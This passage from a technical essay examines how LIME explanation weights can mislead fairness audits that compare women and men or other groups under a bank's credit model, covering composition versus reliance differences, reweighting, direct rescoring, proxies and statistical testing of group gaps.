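For an additive model, most of that work is unnecessary. Ten features with four bins each have only 40 different weights. The analyst can estimate them from as few as four explanations, if the four rows together cover every bin of every feature, and then combine them with each group's bin shares. For the bank's tree-based model at the default width, the result is an approximation, and comparing it with a few hundred actual explanations would show how accurate it is.

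### How published studies aggregate

*Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* reports mean absolute LIME weights for 50 patients from a test set of 434. Left ventricular ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, had the largest weight (0.292), followed by diabetes (0.193), age (0.132), anaemia (0.124) and hypertension (0.099). SHAP gave the same top three but put hypertension fourth.

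The study suggests that the methods' different theoretical foundations may explain the disagreement. There is a more specific reason for yes/no features. When a model is roughly linear, the mean absolute SHAP value of such a feature is its effect multiplied by 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of patients with the condition. This factor is 0.49 for hypertension, which 45 percent of the patients had, and 0.38 for anaemia, which 25 percent had. LIME's mean absolute weight has no such factor, so LIME tends to rank rarer conditions higher than SHAP does.

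To compare the methods, the study divided each set of scores by its largest value. That is reasonable for two methods with different units, but it would hide differences between groups in the overall size of the weights. If every weight were half as large for women as for men, the two rescaled profiles would be identical.

Fifty patients are enough to identify a feature as dominant as ejection fraction but too few to compare the sexes, since only about 27 would be men and 23 women. For the bank's income weights, the mean absolute weights of 25 women and 25 men would typically differ by about 0.008 by chance alone, which is a fifth of the overall mean of 0.04.

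Dieber and Kirrane (2020), in *Why model why?*, counted features instead of averaging weights. They trained four models to predict whether it would rain the next day in Australia, explained 50 observations per model and recorded the top five features in each explanation. For both the decision tree and the logistic regression, afternoon humidity was in the top five for each of the 50 observations, far more than the roughly 16 expected if five of the 16 features were chosen at random each time.

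Counts also don't show how a feature gets onto the list. For the random forest, rainfall ranked first or second whenever the day had been dry, so a dry region and a wet one could have different rainfall counts under the same model.

Dieber and Kirrane copied the explanations into a spreadsheet by hand, which took hours, and their counts contain inconsistencies. For XGBoost, they report 48 appearances of afternoon humidity in one place and 42 in another. Their first-place counts for logistic regression add up to 61, although there were only 50 explanations. They note that no benchmark exists for how many observations such an analysis needs. Fifty explanations are too few to compare groups unless the gap is very large. A feature that makes the top five for 15 of 25 women and 11 of 25 men could easily have the same true share in both groups.

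Yoon and colleagues, who also wrote *LIMIS*, charted mean feature importance by age, sex, marital status, race and education in the Adult dataset of American incomes. Capital gains seemed much more important for people over 25 than for younger people. Capital gains and losses, occupation and native country mattered more for people with advanced degrees. They measured importance by the absolute coefficients of their own local models, which they fit to real training rows chosen by a neural network. They rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so each coefficient is a slope over the feature's full range, not a comparison between bins.

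These charts do not show what LIME would have found. In a separate test on the same data, with small regression trees as surrogates for XGBoost, Yoon and colleagues' method reached an R² of 0.99 and LIME reached 0.50. The charts also show importance by colour and give no margin of error. They can suggest where to look, but if no gap between women and men is visible, a reader can't tell whether the gap is zero or just small.

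Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, state a formula for groups explicitly. They studied models that predict deaths in hospital from intensive-care records. For a group A of N_A patients, they define the importance of feature i as

g_i,A = (1/N_A) Σ φ_i^j

where φ_i^j is the feature's local importance for patient j. They take absolute values of signed scores, so this is the mean absolute weight under another name. They applied it to several attribution methods, but not to LIME. Because the methods have different scales, they then ranked the features within each method. Ethnicity ranked higher for white patients than for other groups, gender higher for men than for women, and age highest for patients of 78 and over.

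Sample size is much less of a concern with 43,005 hospital stays than in the studies with 50 rows. However, the ranks discard the size of the gaps in importance between features, so a feature can rise several places because of a tiny change. The finding on gender also might not carry over to LIME. If being male adds 0.03 to the predicted risk in an additive model, gender gets a LIME weight of +0.03 for men and −0.03 for women, so its mean absolute weight is the same for both.

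Emmanuel and Mitrofanova (2022), in *Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms in Demography*, used SP-LIME to judge whole models. They trained classifiers on Russian survey data to predict outcomes such as divorce and religiosity, used SP-LIME to select rows, and combined the explanations into a list of the most important features. If a sensitive feature such as gender was in the top ten, they treated the model as unfair and replaced it with an average of several models, each trained without one or more of the sensitive features. The result of this test depends heavily on the number of features. The bank has only ten, so age and sex would make the list even if the model ignored both. The test also cannot show differences between women and men, because it produces a single list for everyone.

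## What a difference between group averages can mean

Average LIME weights for women and men can differ because the groups have different feature values (a composition difference) or because the model responds to the same feature differently in each group (a reliance difference). Only a reliance difference supports the analyst's conclusion that the bank's model uses income differently for women and men. With its default settings, LIME can show a large gap when the groups differ only in composition, and almost no gap when the model reverses a feature's effect from one group to the other.

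### One rule, two averages

Take the earlier additive model, in which the average outputs in the four bins of existing debt are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. This model ignores sex. Every borrower in bin b gets the same debt weight, p/(p − 1) × (m_b − m̄), where m_b is the average output in that bin, m̄ is the mean over all the bins and p is the number of bins. If a_b is the share of women in bin b and c_b is the share of men, the gap between their signed means is

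Σ (a_b − c_b) × p/(p − 1) × (m_b − m̄) = p/(p − 1) × Σ (a_b − c_b) × m_b

The term m̄ drops out because the shares add up to 1 in both groups. The gap therefore depends on the model's outputs and on how the groups are spread over the bins. It contains no term for a difference in treatment because the model treats both groups the same way.

The table applies this formula to two pairs of groups. The two groups in each pair make up the whole population, and each bin contains a quarter of the borrowers.

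| Group | Lowest debt | Second | Third | Highest debt | Signed mean | Mean absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME weight in the bin | −0.20 | −0.067 | +0.067 | +0.20 | | |
| Women | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | −0.067 | 0.133 |
| Men | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | +0.067 | 0.133 |
| Younger borrowers | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| Older borrowers | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0.067 |

An analyst comparing the signed means might report that debt counts in favour of women and against men. One comparing the mean absolute weights might report that debt matters three times as much for younger borrowers as for older ones. Both reports would be wrong about the model, which adds 0.10 to every borrower's risk for each step up in debt. LIME's weights are exact here, and a woman and a man in the same bin get the same weight.

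The gap in signed means can still show an auditor that women's smaller debts are part of the reason the model predicts lower risks for them. Debt contributes an average of 0.20 to women's predicted risk and 0.30 to men's, and the gap of −0.133 is this difference of −0.10 multiplied by 4/3.

A significant difference between groups' average SHAP values doesn't show whether the groups differ in their feature values or in how the model uses the feature. Navya and colleagues ran t-tests on SHAP values and inferred from the gap for age (t = −6.98) that their credit models assess women and men by different signals. In a linear model, a borrower's SHAP value for age is the coefficient multiplied by the difference between the borrower's age and the average age. Shifting or rescaling all the values doesn't change the size of a t-statistic, so a t-test on these SHAP values gives a t-statistic of the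 same size as a t-test on the ages themselves, whether the coefficient is large or tiny. If the researchers tested all 30,000 records, a difference in average age of about 0.08 standard deviations would be enough to produce their result. The equivalence between the two tests is exact for logistic regressions explained on the log-odds scale, which may include some of their models, and only approximate for their XGBoost models.

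Comparing whole distributions instead of averages has the same weakness. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, define equal treatment as having the same distribution of explanations in both groups, and test for it by training a classifier to predict a person's group from the explanation. In the table, such a classifier could always tell younger from older borrowers, because only younger borrowers have debt weights of −0.20 or +0.20. The test would detect a difference that average predictions don't show, since debt contributes 0.25 to the average risk of both age groups. But it would count that difference as unequal treatment, even though the model applies the same rule to everyone.

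*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of patients in treatment for opioid addiction, plots the SHAP values of sensitive attributes by subgroup and suggests that the model may rely on different combinations of features for different subgroups. Such plots can't establish this, because the values can differ between subgroups even when the model uses every other feature in the same way for both. If being male adds to the predicted risk in an additive model, men get positive values for sex and women get negative ones, so the two histograms separate completely.

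### How LIME hides a real difference

Now suppose the model does treat the groups differently. Sex is one of its ten features, and debt in the highest quarter raises a woman's predicted risk by 0.20 but lowers a man's by 0.20. When LIME explains the prediction for a woman in that quarter, the weight it gives her debt mixes the two effects, as in the earlier income example, because the kernel weights perturbed borrowers of her own sex only slightly more heavily than the others.

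Each feature that falls outside the explained row's bin or category multiplies a perturbed row's influence by

r = exp(−1 / (2 × width²))

With d features and the code's default width of 0.75√d, r = exp(−0.889/d), which is 0.915 for ten features. Let q be the share of the training table that belongs to the person's own group. Perturbed rows from that group make up a share q of the total and keep their full influence. The other rows make up 1 − q, and the mismatch in group multiplies their influence by r. The other features are independent of group in the perturbed rows, so they affect both parts equally and cancel. The person's own group then has this share of the influence:

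s = q / (q + (1 − q) × r)

The LIME weight is s times the feature's effect in the person's own group plus (1 − s) times its effect in the other group. If these effects are +δ and −δ respectively, the weight is (2s − 1) × δ.

For two groups of equal size, s is 0.522, so LIME shows 4.4 percent of the true effect. The woman's debt weight is +0.009, and the weight for a man in the same bin is −0.009. That is a difference of only 0.018, compared with 0.40 between the model's responses.

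LIME's explanations are less accurate for a small group. Suppose the feature's effect is +0.20 in a minority that makes up 10 percent of the table and −0.20 in the majority. When LIME explains a minority member's prediction, that person's own group contributes only 10.8 percent of the influence on the feature's weight, which is −0.157. The weight for a majority member in the same debt bin is −0.163. An adviser who relied on LIME would tell the minority borrower that high debt had lowered their predicted risk, when it had raised that risk by 0.20.

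The default width grows with the number of features, which makes the problem worse in larger tables.

| Features | Own group's influence, equal groups | Share of the true difference shown | Own group's influence, 10% minority | Share of the true difference shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 22% | 15% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 52% | 4.4% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 50.4% | 0.9% | 10.2% | 0.3% |

As in the income example, narrowing the kernel is impractical here. For a 10 percent minority to have 95 percent of the influence on its own explanations, the kernel width would have to be about 0.31, which would leave too few perturbed rows with meaningful weight.

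These results assume that the model and LIME both receive group membership as a single categorical column, that LIME draws enough perturbed rows, and that the ridge penalty is negligible. They also assume that the feature's effect depends only on group. Garreau and von Luxburg prove their theorems only for continuous features, but the calculation above requires just that LIME samples each feature independently and that its kernel is a product of one factor per feature.

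The code in *lime tabular* has both properties. When binning is on, a single loop draws every column at the training table's frequencies, regardless of the explained person's group. A minority that makes up 10 percent of the training table therefore appears in about 500 of the 4,999 perturbed rows. LIME's official documentation describes the same sampling. Switching binning off doesn't help, because categorical columns keep their 0/1 codes and a group mismatch still multiplies the influence by r.

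Averaging can hide even the small difference that remains between women and men. If both groups have the same debts, with a quarter of each group in each bin, a woman's weight is +0.009 in the highest bin and −0.003 in the other three. A man's weights are the same with the signs reversed. Both groups then have a signed mean of zero and a mean absolute weight of 0.004. The gap would be zero even if LIME showed the effects in full, because both signed means would still be zero and both mean absolute weights would be 0.10. To find a reversal like this, the analyst has to compare women and men within the same bin.

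### Comparing people with the same feature values

Comparing within bins also removes a composition difference. In the first example, the debt weights of women and men are identical in every bin, so the gap of −0.133 must come from the different shares. But ten features with four bins each give about a million combinations, most of them empty. Reweighting avoids the need for exact matches.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of this for measures of model performance, such as accuracy. The paper shows that the performance gaps between subgroups that analysts often treat as evidence of unfairness will generally appear even when a model predicts as well as possible for every subgroup, because the subgroups have different distributions of features and outcomes. The researchers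 therefore compare each subgroup with the whole population, reweighted to have the subgroup's distribution of a chosen variable.

The same procedure works for LIME weights. If the bank has equal numbers of women and men, women make up 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent of the four debt bins. The analyst counts every borrower, male or female, in proportion to the percentage of women in that borrower's bin. The average debt weight of this reweighted population is −0.067, the same as the women's average, so debt levels account for the entire gap. With many features, the analyst can train a model to estimate each borrower's probability of being a woman and use that probability in place of the bin percentages.

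Pfohl and his co-authors tested their method on American census survey data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in the features explained much of the gap in performance when the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, but less when it was to predict enrolment in public health insurance. For the insurance task, adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs also improved its predictions for nearly all groups, which suggests that the features relate to enrolment differently across groups.

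Three of Pfohl and colleagues' warnings apply to LIME averages. First, the groups may hardly overlap. If almost no men have debts in the lowest quarter, a few unusual men will represent all the others, and reweighting can't supply the missing comparison. Second, when the features separate the groups well, a model can infer group membership from them, so leaving out the group column changes little. Third, a controlled comparison can make a bad model look good, because even an arbitrarily poor model can pass their test if it ignores group membership.

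The last warning applies more strongly to LIME. If the model doesn't receive sex, its explanations depend only on the other features, so matching women and men on all of those features always removes the gap in their average explanations, apart from sampling noise. The bank can't treat this as evidence that the model is fair, because the same would happen with any model that doesn't receive sex.

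Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, turn the matched comparison into a definition that requires explanations to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same task-relevant features. They also argue that methods that explain a finished model from outside can't certify that it reasons fairly. The minority example supports this argument. Two borrowers who match on every feature except group get debt weights of −0.157 and −0.163, which nearly meet the definition, but the model's responses have opposite signs.

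### Group-specific reference points

Several attribution methods compare a person with a reference point, and some researchers use a different one for each group. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, show how this creates a false gap between groups. They use integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from the reference point to the person. For a linear model, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the reference value.

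In their example, one applicant earns $60,000 and belongs to a group with an average income of $50,000. Another earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. If the model gives income the same weight for both, comparing each applicant with their own group's average produces attributions proportional to 10 and 7. When $50,000 is the reference for both, the attributions are proportional to 10 and 12. The higher earner now has the larger attribution, and the difference comes only from the $2,000 gap in income.

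Popoola and Sheppard therefore use the same reference point for both members of a pair. They pair each person with the most similar member of the opposite group who had the same true outcome, measuring similarity on financial features only. Their distance score is 0 when two explanations point in the same direction, 0.71 when they are at right angles, and 1 when they point in opposite directions. On German credit data, an ordinary neural network scored 0.56 on average. Adding the distance score to the training objective reduced that average to 0.21.

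The score of 0.56 doesn't establish that the network uses different reasoning for women and men. The researchers matched people on seven of the dataset's 20 features, so matched people can still differ on the other 13. Two people with different values get different attributions under a single linear rule, as the figures of 10 and 12 show. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that a model that treats all groups alike can score above zero, which they attribute to imperfect matches. This effect could be large. In their synthetic data, only financial features determined the outcome, and these were independent of group, yet most of the methods they compared placed between 39 and 99 percent of people in the category "same prediction, different reasoning". Scoring pairs of similar people from the same group would show how much of the score comes from imperfect matches alone.

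In an earlier proposal, *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) deliberately vary the reference point. They explain the model's prediction for each person twice, once against the average of each group's members who share that person's true outcome, and penalise the model during training if the two explanations differ. Because both explanations are for the same person, the comparison can be affected by differences between the group averages but not by differences between individuals.

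Suppose a linear model gives equal coefficients to income and savings. A person earns 60,000, and the average income is 50,000 in the first group and 55,000 in the second. The person's savings are 10,000 above the average in both groups. Compared with the first group's averages, income accounts for 10,000 of the 20,000 total difference, or 50 percent of the attribution. Compared with the second group's, it accounts for 5,000 of 15,000, or 33 percent. The penalty would push the model to rely less on income, although the model already treats income consistently, with the same coefficient for everyone. A bank that wants to avoid features whose averages differ between groups might still want this result.

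If women and men have separate LIME explainers, each with its own bins, the reference points are also specific to each group. A woman and a man with the same income can then get different weights for it, even when the model applies the same rule to both.

### Querying the model directly

If the model receives sex as an input, the bank can change that value and rerun the model. In the example of opposite effects, rescoring a woman as a man lowers her predicted risk by 0.40 if she is in the highest debt bin and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The test shows whether sex affects the prediction for a given person, but not which other feature is involved.

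Four scores for the same person answer that question:

[f(high debt, woman) − f(low debt, woman)] − [f(high debt, man) − f(low debt, man)]

Here the result is 0.20 − (−0.20) = 0.40. The same borrowers appear on both sides of the subtraction, so a composition difference can't arise. Averaging over a common sample gives the reliance difference for that population. For 1,000 borrowers, the test takes 4,000 model queries, four per borrower, which is fewer than LIME uses to explain one borrower.

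Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, applies a similar test to software that scores job candidates. He sets the protected attributes and their close proxies to the values of the advantaged group, rescores the candidate and flags the decision if it changes. On American census data, the size of the change in score identified the decisions that changed with an AUC of 0.963, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This AUC is high partly because the same rescoring defines which decisions count as changed. The more informative result for users of attributions is that the protected features' share of the total attribution had an AUC of only 0.265, because it doesn't account for how close a candidate is to the cut-off.

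Barach warns against using the population average as the baseline, because a decision that used no protected information could then appear biased. That can't happen in a direct rescoring, because changing sex to any value doesn't affect the score of a model that ignores it. But an average baseline still creates a candidate who is, say, one-third female, and when a model does use sex, this baseline gives people in both groups a non-zero shift. It is better to score each person under both real values of sex.

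Changing one attribute can still produce a combination of features that few real people have. Popoola and Sheppard give the example of changing an applicant's race but not their postcode in a segregated city. They prefer comparing matched real people for this reason. The bank can keep the direct test and restrict it to borrowers whose other features are common in both groups.

An analyst who wants to keep using LIME can hold sex fixed while LIME perturbs the other features. The simplest way is to add a small function between LIME and the model. In every perturbed row, it replaces the sex with that of the person being explained. The income and debt bins stay the same for everyone. In the example, women in the highest debt bin then get a weight of +0.20 and men get −0.20. The weight for sex becomes zero, so the analyst needs a separate test for its direct effect. The analyst could instead use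 the library's `training_data_stats` option, which lets the user supply the sampling frequencies.

Plots can show where the responses differ. The analyst takes one sample of borrowers, sets everyone's sex to "female", and plots the model's average output as everyone's debt is set to a series of levels. Repeating this with "male" gives a second curve. Parallel curves mean that the model responds to debt the same way on average. If one curve rises over a range of debt where the other falls, the average effect of debt there has opposite signs for women and men. In the example of opposite effects, the two curves coincide until the highest quarter of debt, where the "female" curve rises by 0.20 and the "male" curve falls by 0.20. Both curves must use the same sample, because plotting each sex's curve from its own rows would bring back differences in their other features. If debt is closely related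 to other features, accumulated local effects are safer. This method averages small changes in the output among real borrowers near each debt level, so it avoids most impossible combinations, but it needs plenty of data in every range.

Permutation importance combines the model's response to a feature with the group's composition, which limits its use for comparing groups. The analyst shuffles debt within each group and compares how much the model's error rises. For a linear model whose errors are unrelated to debt, the mean squared error rises by twice the squared coefficient times the variance of debt in the group. If the standard deviation of debt is half as large for women as for men, debt gets a quarter of the importance for women, even though the coefficient is the same. In general, the importance also depends on how well debt predicts real defaults.

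Finally, the analyst can add an interaction term to the surrogate. LIME's surrogate has one term for debt and one for sex, so it cannot represent an effect of debt that depends on sex. Adding a term for "high debt and female" fixes this, and its coefficient directly estimates the difference of 0.40. With 5,000 equally weighted rows and a remaining standard deviation of 0.15 in the outputs, the coefficient's standard error is about 0.010 for groups of equal size and 0.016 for a 10 percent minority.

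The table compares these approaches on the two debt examples. Each figure is the value for women minus the value for men.

| Comparison | One rule, different debts | Opposite effects, same debts |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | −0.133 | 0 |
| Mean absolute weight | 0 | 0 |
| Signed mean after reweighting for debt | 0 | 0 |
| LIME weight in the highest debt bin | 0 | +0.018 |
| The same, with sex held fixed | 0 | +0.40 |
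| Four-score test, high against lower debt | 0 | +0.40 |

The analyst also has to decide whether to measure the model's response in probabilities or log-odds. A logistic regression may add the same amount to everybody's log-odds for high debt, yet change their probabilities by different amounts. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a risk of 0.10 to 0.23 and a risk of 0.30 to 0.54. If one group has higher risks for other reasons, high debt can therefore change its probabilities by a different amount even though the change in log-odds is the same for everyone. LIME normally explains probabilities, so the analyst should run the other tests on probabilities too, and check whether any difference disappears on the log-odds scale.

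### When the model never sees the group

Lenders often remove sex and race from their models. The analyst can then no longer rerun the model with a borrower's sex changed, but other features may still reveal the borrower's sex. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls such features proxies and gives names on CVs as an example. A combination of features, such as a person's browsing history, can also be a proxy. Navya and her co-authors predicted gender from the other columns of their credit data with an AUC of up to 0.65. Given one random woman and one random man, a model with that AUC ranks them correctly 65 percent of the time.

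A moderate average like this can hide features that reveal a few people's sex with certainty. Suppose 1 percent of the bank's borrowers receive maternity benefits, all of them women, and half of all borrowers are women. The correlation between receiving the benefit and sex is only 0.10. If the benefit adds 0.30 to the predicted risk, LIME gives it a weight of +0.30 for borrowers who receive it and −0.30 for everyone else. The signed means are −0.288 for women and −0.300 for men, and the mean absolute weights are equal. This is by definition a composition difference, since the model applies the same rule to everybody, but only women can have their predicted risk raised by that rule.

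Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test for such pockets. Sharma, who works for the online lender Upstart, divides a feature's values into regions and looks for the region with the highest proportion of group members. The feature counts as a proxy if this proportion reaches a threshold T. A fixed threshold would be unfair to small groups. Reaching 95 percent requires evidence that multiplies the odds of membership by 19 for a group that makes up half the population, but by about 614 for a group that makes up 3 percent. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of evidence B and calculates the threshold from the group's share π of the population:

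T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 19, the threshold is 95 percent for a group that makes up half the population, 68 percent for one that makes up 10 percent, and 37 percent for one that makes up 3 percent. The bank still has to choose B and the size of the regions, which can't be too small because very small regions produce false alarms. Lenders rarely record race and usually estimate it from names and addresses. Sharma notes that such estimates pull a region's measured proportion towards the population average, so the threshold has to be lower. The estimates would similarly blur a comparison of LIME averages, because each estimated group contains members of the other.

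The test examines one feature at a time and does not involve the lending model, so it can't show whether the model uses a proxy. A model can also use a proxy to change the effect of another feature. Suppose the bank drops the sex column, and 80 percent of women and 20 percent of men rent their homes. Suppose also that high debt raises the predicted risk by 0.20 for renters and lowers it by 0.20 for everyone else. Among borrowers with high debt, the average effect of that debt is then +0.12 for women and −0.12 for men. LIME mixes renters with non-renters just as it mixed women with men, so the average debt weights are +0.006 for women and −0.006 for men.

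Whether this is a reliance difference depends on which features the analyst holds constant. The model treats a woman who rents the same as a man who rents, so the difference disappears when the analyst matches applicants on both debt and housing status, but not when matching on debt alone. The bank has to decide whether housing status is a legitimate reason to treat debt differently, because no attribution method can determine that.

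*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) proves a related result. If known facts about applicants allow one feature to stand in for a protected attribute, there are two decision processes that agree on every possible applicant, even though one counts as biased. In one of its credit examples, no single woman ever applies for a car loan, so a bank that rejects single men who want car loans makes the same decisions as a bank that rejects all single people who want them. LIME would still explain the two banks' decisions differently, because its perturbed rows include single women who want car loans. Sex would get a weight at the first bank and none at the second.

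## Testing a difference and searching many subgroups

The analyst's gap of 0.04 between women's and men's average income weights is evidence of a real difference only if chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap that large. The strength of the evidence depends partly on how many gaps the analyst examined. A gap of 0.04 between two groups chosen in advance can be convincing, but the largest of a thousand gaps could reach 0.04 through noise alone.

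### The error in a group average

A gap between two average LIME weights varies at random because the analyst explains only some borrowers, LIME draws random perturbed rows for each of them, and the bank could have trained a slightly different model. With n people in each group and k LIME runs per person, the standard error of the gap is

√( 2 × (σ_p² + σ_r²/k) / n + τ² )

where σ_p is the standard deviation of the weights between people, σ_r is the standard deviation between runs for the same person, and τ is the standard deviation of the gap across retrained models.

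For example, suppose the gap between 200 women and 200 men is 0.04, with one LIME run per person and standard deviations of 0.12 between people and 0.03 between runs. For the current model, the standard error of the gap is about 0.012 and the 95 percent interval runs from 0.016 to 0.064. If the gap also varies across retrained models with a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error rises to about 0.024 and the interval runs from −0.006 to 0.086, which includes zero.

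| Design | Standard error, current model | Standard error, including retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people per group, one run each | 0.0124 | 0.0235 |
| 200 people per group, ten runs each | 0.0120 | 0.0233 |
| 2,000 people per group, one run each | 0.0039 | 0.0204 |
| 200 people per group, one run on each of ten retrained models | – | 0.0136 |

Extra runs barely help, because explanations vary much more between people than between runs. Extra people help a lot if the question is about the current model, but they can't bring the second figure below 0.02. Only explaining several retrained models reduces that 0.02, and the result describes the bank's training procedure rather than the model it uses today. Any bias in the weights remains, however many runs, people or models are used.

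The analyst can start estimating these quantities with the standard deviation of single-run weights across people. It already includes the noise between runs (√(0.12² + 0.03²) = 0.124), so adding that noise again would count it twice. For τ, the analyst can use the standard deviation of the gap across the 20 retrained models from the earlier stability test. The formula also assumes that LIME draws new perturbed rows for each person. If the analyst resets the random seed before every explanation, all borrowers get the same perturbed rows and share much of the sampling error, and averaging over people doesn't remove that shared error.

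Small groups have less certain averages. With 350 people in one group and 50 in the other, the standard error for the current model is 0.019 instead of 0.012, although the total is still 400. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) make the same point about explanation scores in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*. Using posts about eight demographic groups, they measured how well the words that Integrated Gradients and SHAP highlighted for hate-speech classifiers matched those that human annotators marked.

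### Intervals and permutation tests

A bootstrap interval replaces the formula with resampling. The analyst draws 200 women with replacement from the original 200, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst does the same for the men and recomputes the gap between the groups. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the gaps form the interval. The same method works for mean absolute weights, medians and ratios. The interval accounts for variation from retraining only if the analyst also resamples the training table and retrains the model in each repetition.

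The analyst should resample people, not individual runs. Ten runs for each of 200 women produce 2,000 weights, and treating them as independent gives a standard error of 0.0039 instead of 0.0120. A similar problem can arise when one case belongs to several groups. Talukdar and colleagues evaluated 27,566 entries from a collection of 20,148 posts, so some posts must appear more than once. They report bootstrap intervals and a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares ranks across several groups, but the repeated posts violate the test's assumption that observations are independent.

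Resampling can't add cases that the sample lacks. In the earlier example of maternity benefits, 2 percent of women have a weight of +0.30 for the benefit and everyone else has −0.30. A sample of 200 women includes four recipients on average, but about 2 percent of samples that size include none. In those samples, every weight is −0.30 apart from LIME's noise, so the bootstrap interval has almost no width and misses the true average.

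A permutation test asks how large a gap would be if group labels had nothing to do with the weights. The analyst shuffles the labels "woman" and "man" among the 400 people and recomputes the gap, perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is

(1 + number of shuffled gaps at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

A small p-value indicates that the weights have different distributions in the two groups, but a difference in composition can cause this even when the model treats the groups the same way. In the earlier example of one rule for debt, the signed means differ by 0.133. With 200 people per group, that is ten standard errors, so almost no shuffle would produce a difference that large.

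Shuffling labels only among people in the same debt bin gives the opposite answer. Everyone in a bin has the same debt weight, so the shuffles don't change either group's average or the gap between them, and the p-value is 1. This restricted test checks whether women and men with the same debt get different weights, which is much closer to the analyst's question. With several features, the analyst can shuffle within sets of similar borrowers.

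### Many features and many groups

The bank's table has ten features. If an analyst tests each at the 5 percent level and none differs between the groups, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40 percent, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so a difference is significant only if its p-value is below 0.005. The gap of 0.04 has a p-value of 0.0012 for the current model, which is below that threshold. It would not be significant if the analyst had tested ten features in each of five pairs of groups, because the threshold would then be 0.001.

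Navya and colleagues' t-statistics for education (2.40) and marital status (−2.09) correspond to p-values of about 0.016 and 0.037, so neither is significant after a Bonferroni correction for four or more features. The t-statistic for age (−6.98) easily remains significant.

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when features are related. A permutation test can account for those relationships if each shuffle keeps a person's ten weights together. The analyst divides each feature's gap by its standard error, records the largest of the ten results in every shuffle, and reports only the features whose result in the unshuffled data exceeds 95 percent of these maxima. A first exploration can use the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps rather than the chance of any false alarm.

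Comparing the highest and lowest of many groups creates the same problem. Talukdar and colleagues define their explanation fairness gap as the largest difference between any two group averages. With eight groups of 200 people and a standard deviation of 0.124, this gap would average about 0.025 even if all the groups were alike, and it would exceed 0.037 in one sample out of 20. A gap of 0.04 is therefore much weaker evidence of a real difference when it comes from the two most extreme of eight groups than when it comes from two groups chosen in advance.

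They also report Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation within the groups. The bank's gap has a d of 0.32 whether the analyst explains predictions for 200 people per group or 20,000, but the p-value for any non-zero gap becomes tiny if the sample is large enough.

### Comparing whole distributions

Two groups can have the same average weights even when their explanations differ. Mougan and colleagues' classifier predicts a person's group from all the weights in the explanation together. If the explanations are unrelated to group, its AUC on held-out people should be near 0.5. With 100 held-out people from each group, the AUC would then be below about 0.57 in 95 percent of samples.

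Mougan and colleagues worked mainly with Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, and also tried LIME as a substitute. In principle, their test can find differences that don't show up in average LIME weights. In the earlier example of opposite effects, women have debt weights of +0.009 in the highest bin and −0.003 elsewhere, while men have −0.009 and +0.003. Both averages are zero, but no woman shares a value with any man, so a classifier could separate the groups perfectly if the weights had no noise. With 5,000 perturbed rows, the noise would have a standard deviation of around 0.005, making it hard to distinguish values only 0.006 apart. Using 50,000 rows would cut the standard deviation to about 0.0016.

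The classifier can also succeed using only the LIME weight for sex, which identifies the group in an additive model that uses sex. The test then correctly detects that the model uses sex, but it shows nothing about income or debt. An analyst interested in those features should leave the weight for sex out of the classifier's inputs.

Wang, Huang and Yao (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, use a different test. They match people from the two groups who have similar features, which reduces composition differences, and then compare the two sets of explanations by maximum mean discrepancy. This measure is large when explanations resemble others from the same group more than those from the other group. The paper uses SHAP explanations. With default LIME, the test would have the same problem as the classifier, because matched women and men get nearly equal weights.

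### Feature importance disparity

All these tests need groups defined in advance. In *Model Explanation Disparities as a Fairness Diagnostic*, an early version of their 2024 paper, Chang, Fishman and Neel (2023) proposed an algorithm that searches for groups based on feature importance disparity (FID), the difference between a feature's importance in a subgroup and in the whole dataset.

Let w_ij be the LIME weight of feature j for person i, and let g_i be 1 if the person belongs to the subgroup and 0 if not. For a sample of n people, the disparity and its averaged form are

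FID = | Σ g_i × w_ij − Σ w_ij |

AVG-FID = | (Σ g_i × w_ij) / (Σ g_i) − (1/n) × Σ w_ij |

The published definitions of FID and AVG-FID take the expected value over random datasets. Both keep the signs of the weights, so AVG-FID compares signed means. Plain FID compares sums, so it depends heavily on group size. If 1,000 borrowers all have an income weight of 0.05, a subgroup of 50 has an FID of 47.5 and an AVG-FID of zero. Chang and colleagues report the averaged form but use sums in the search because sums are easier to optimise.

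They define a subgroup by a rule that combines several sensitive attributes. In their experiments, the rule multiplies each attribute by a coefficient, adds up the results and includes everyone whose total is above zero. Such a rule can describe young unmarried women, for example, and it can use age directly instead of dividing it into ranges. The definitions also allow partial membership, so a biracial person can count as half a member of each of two racial groups.

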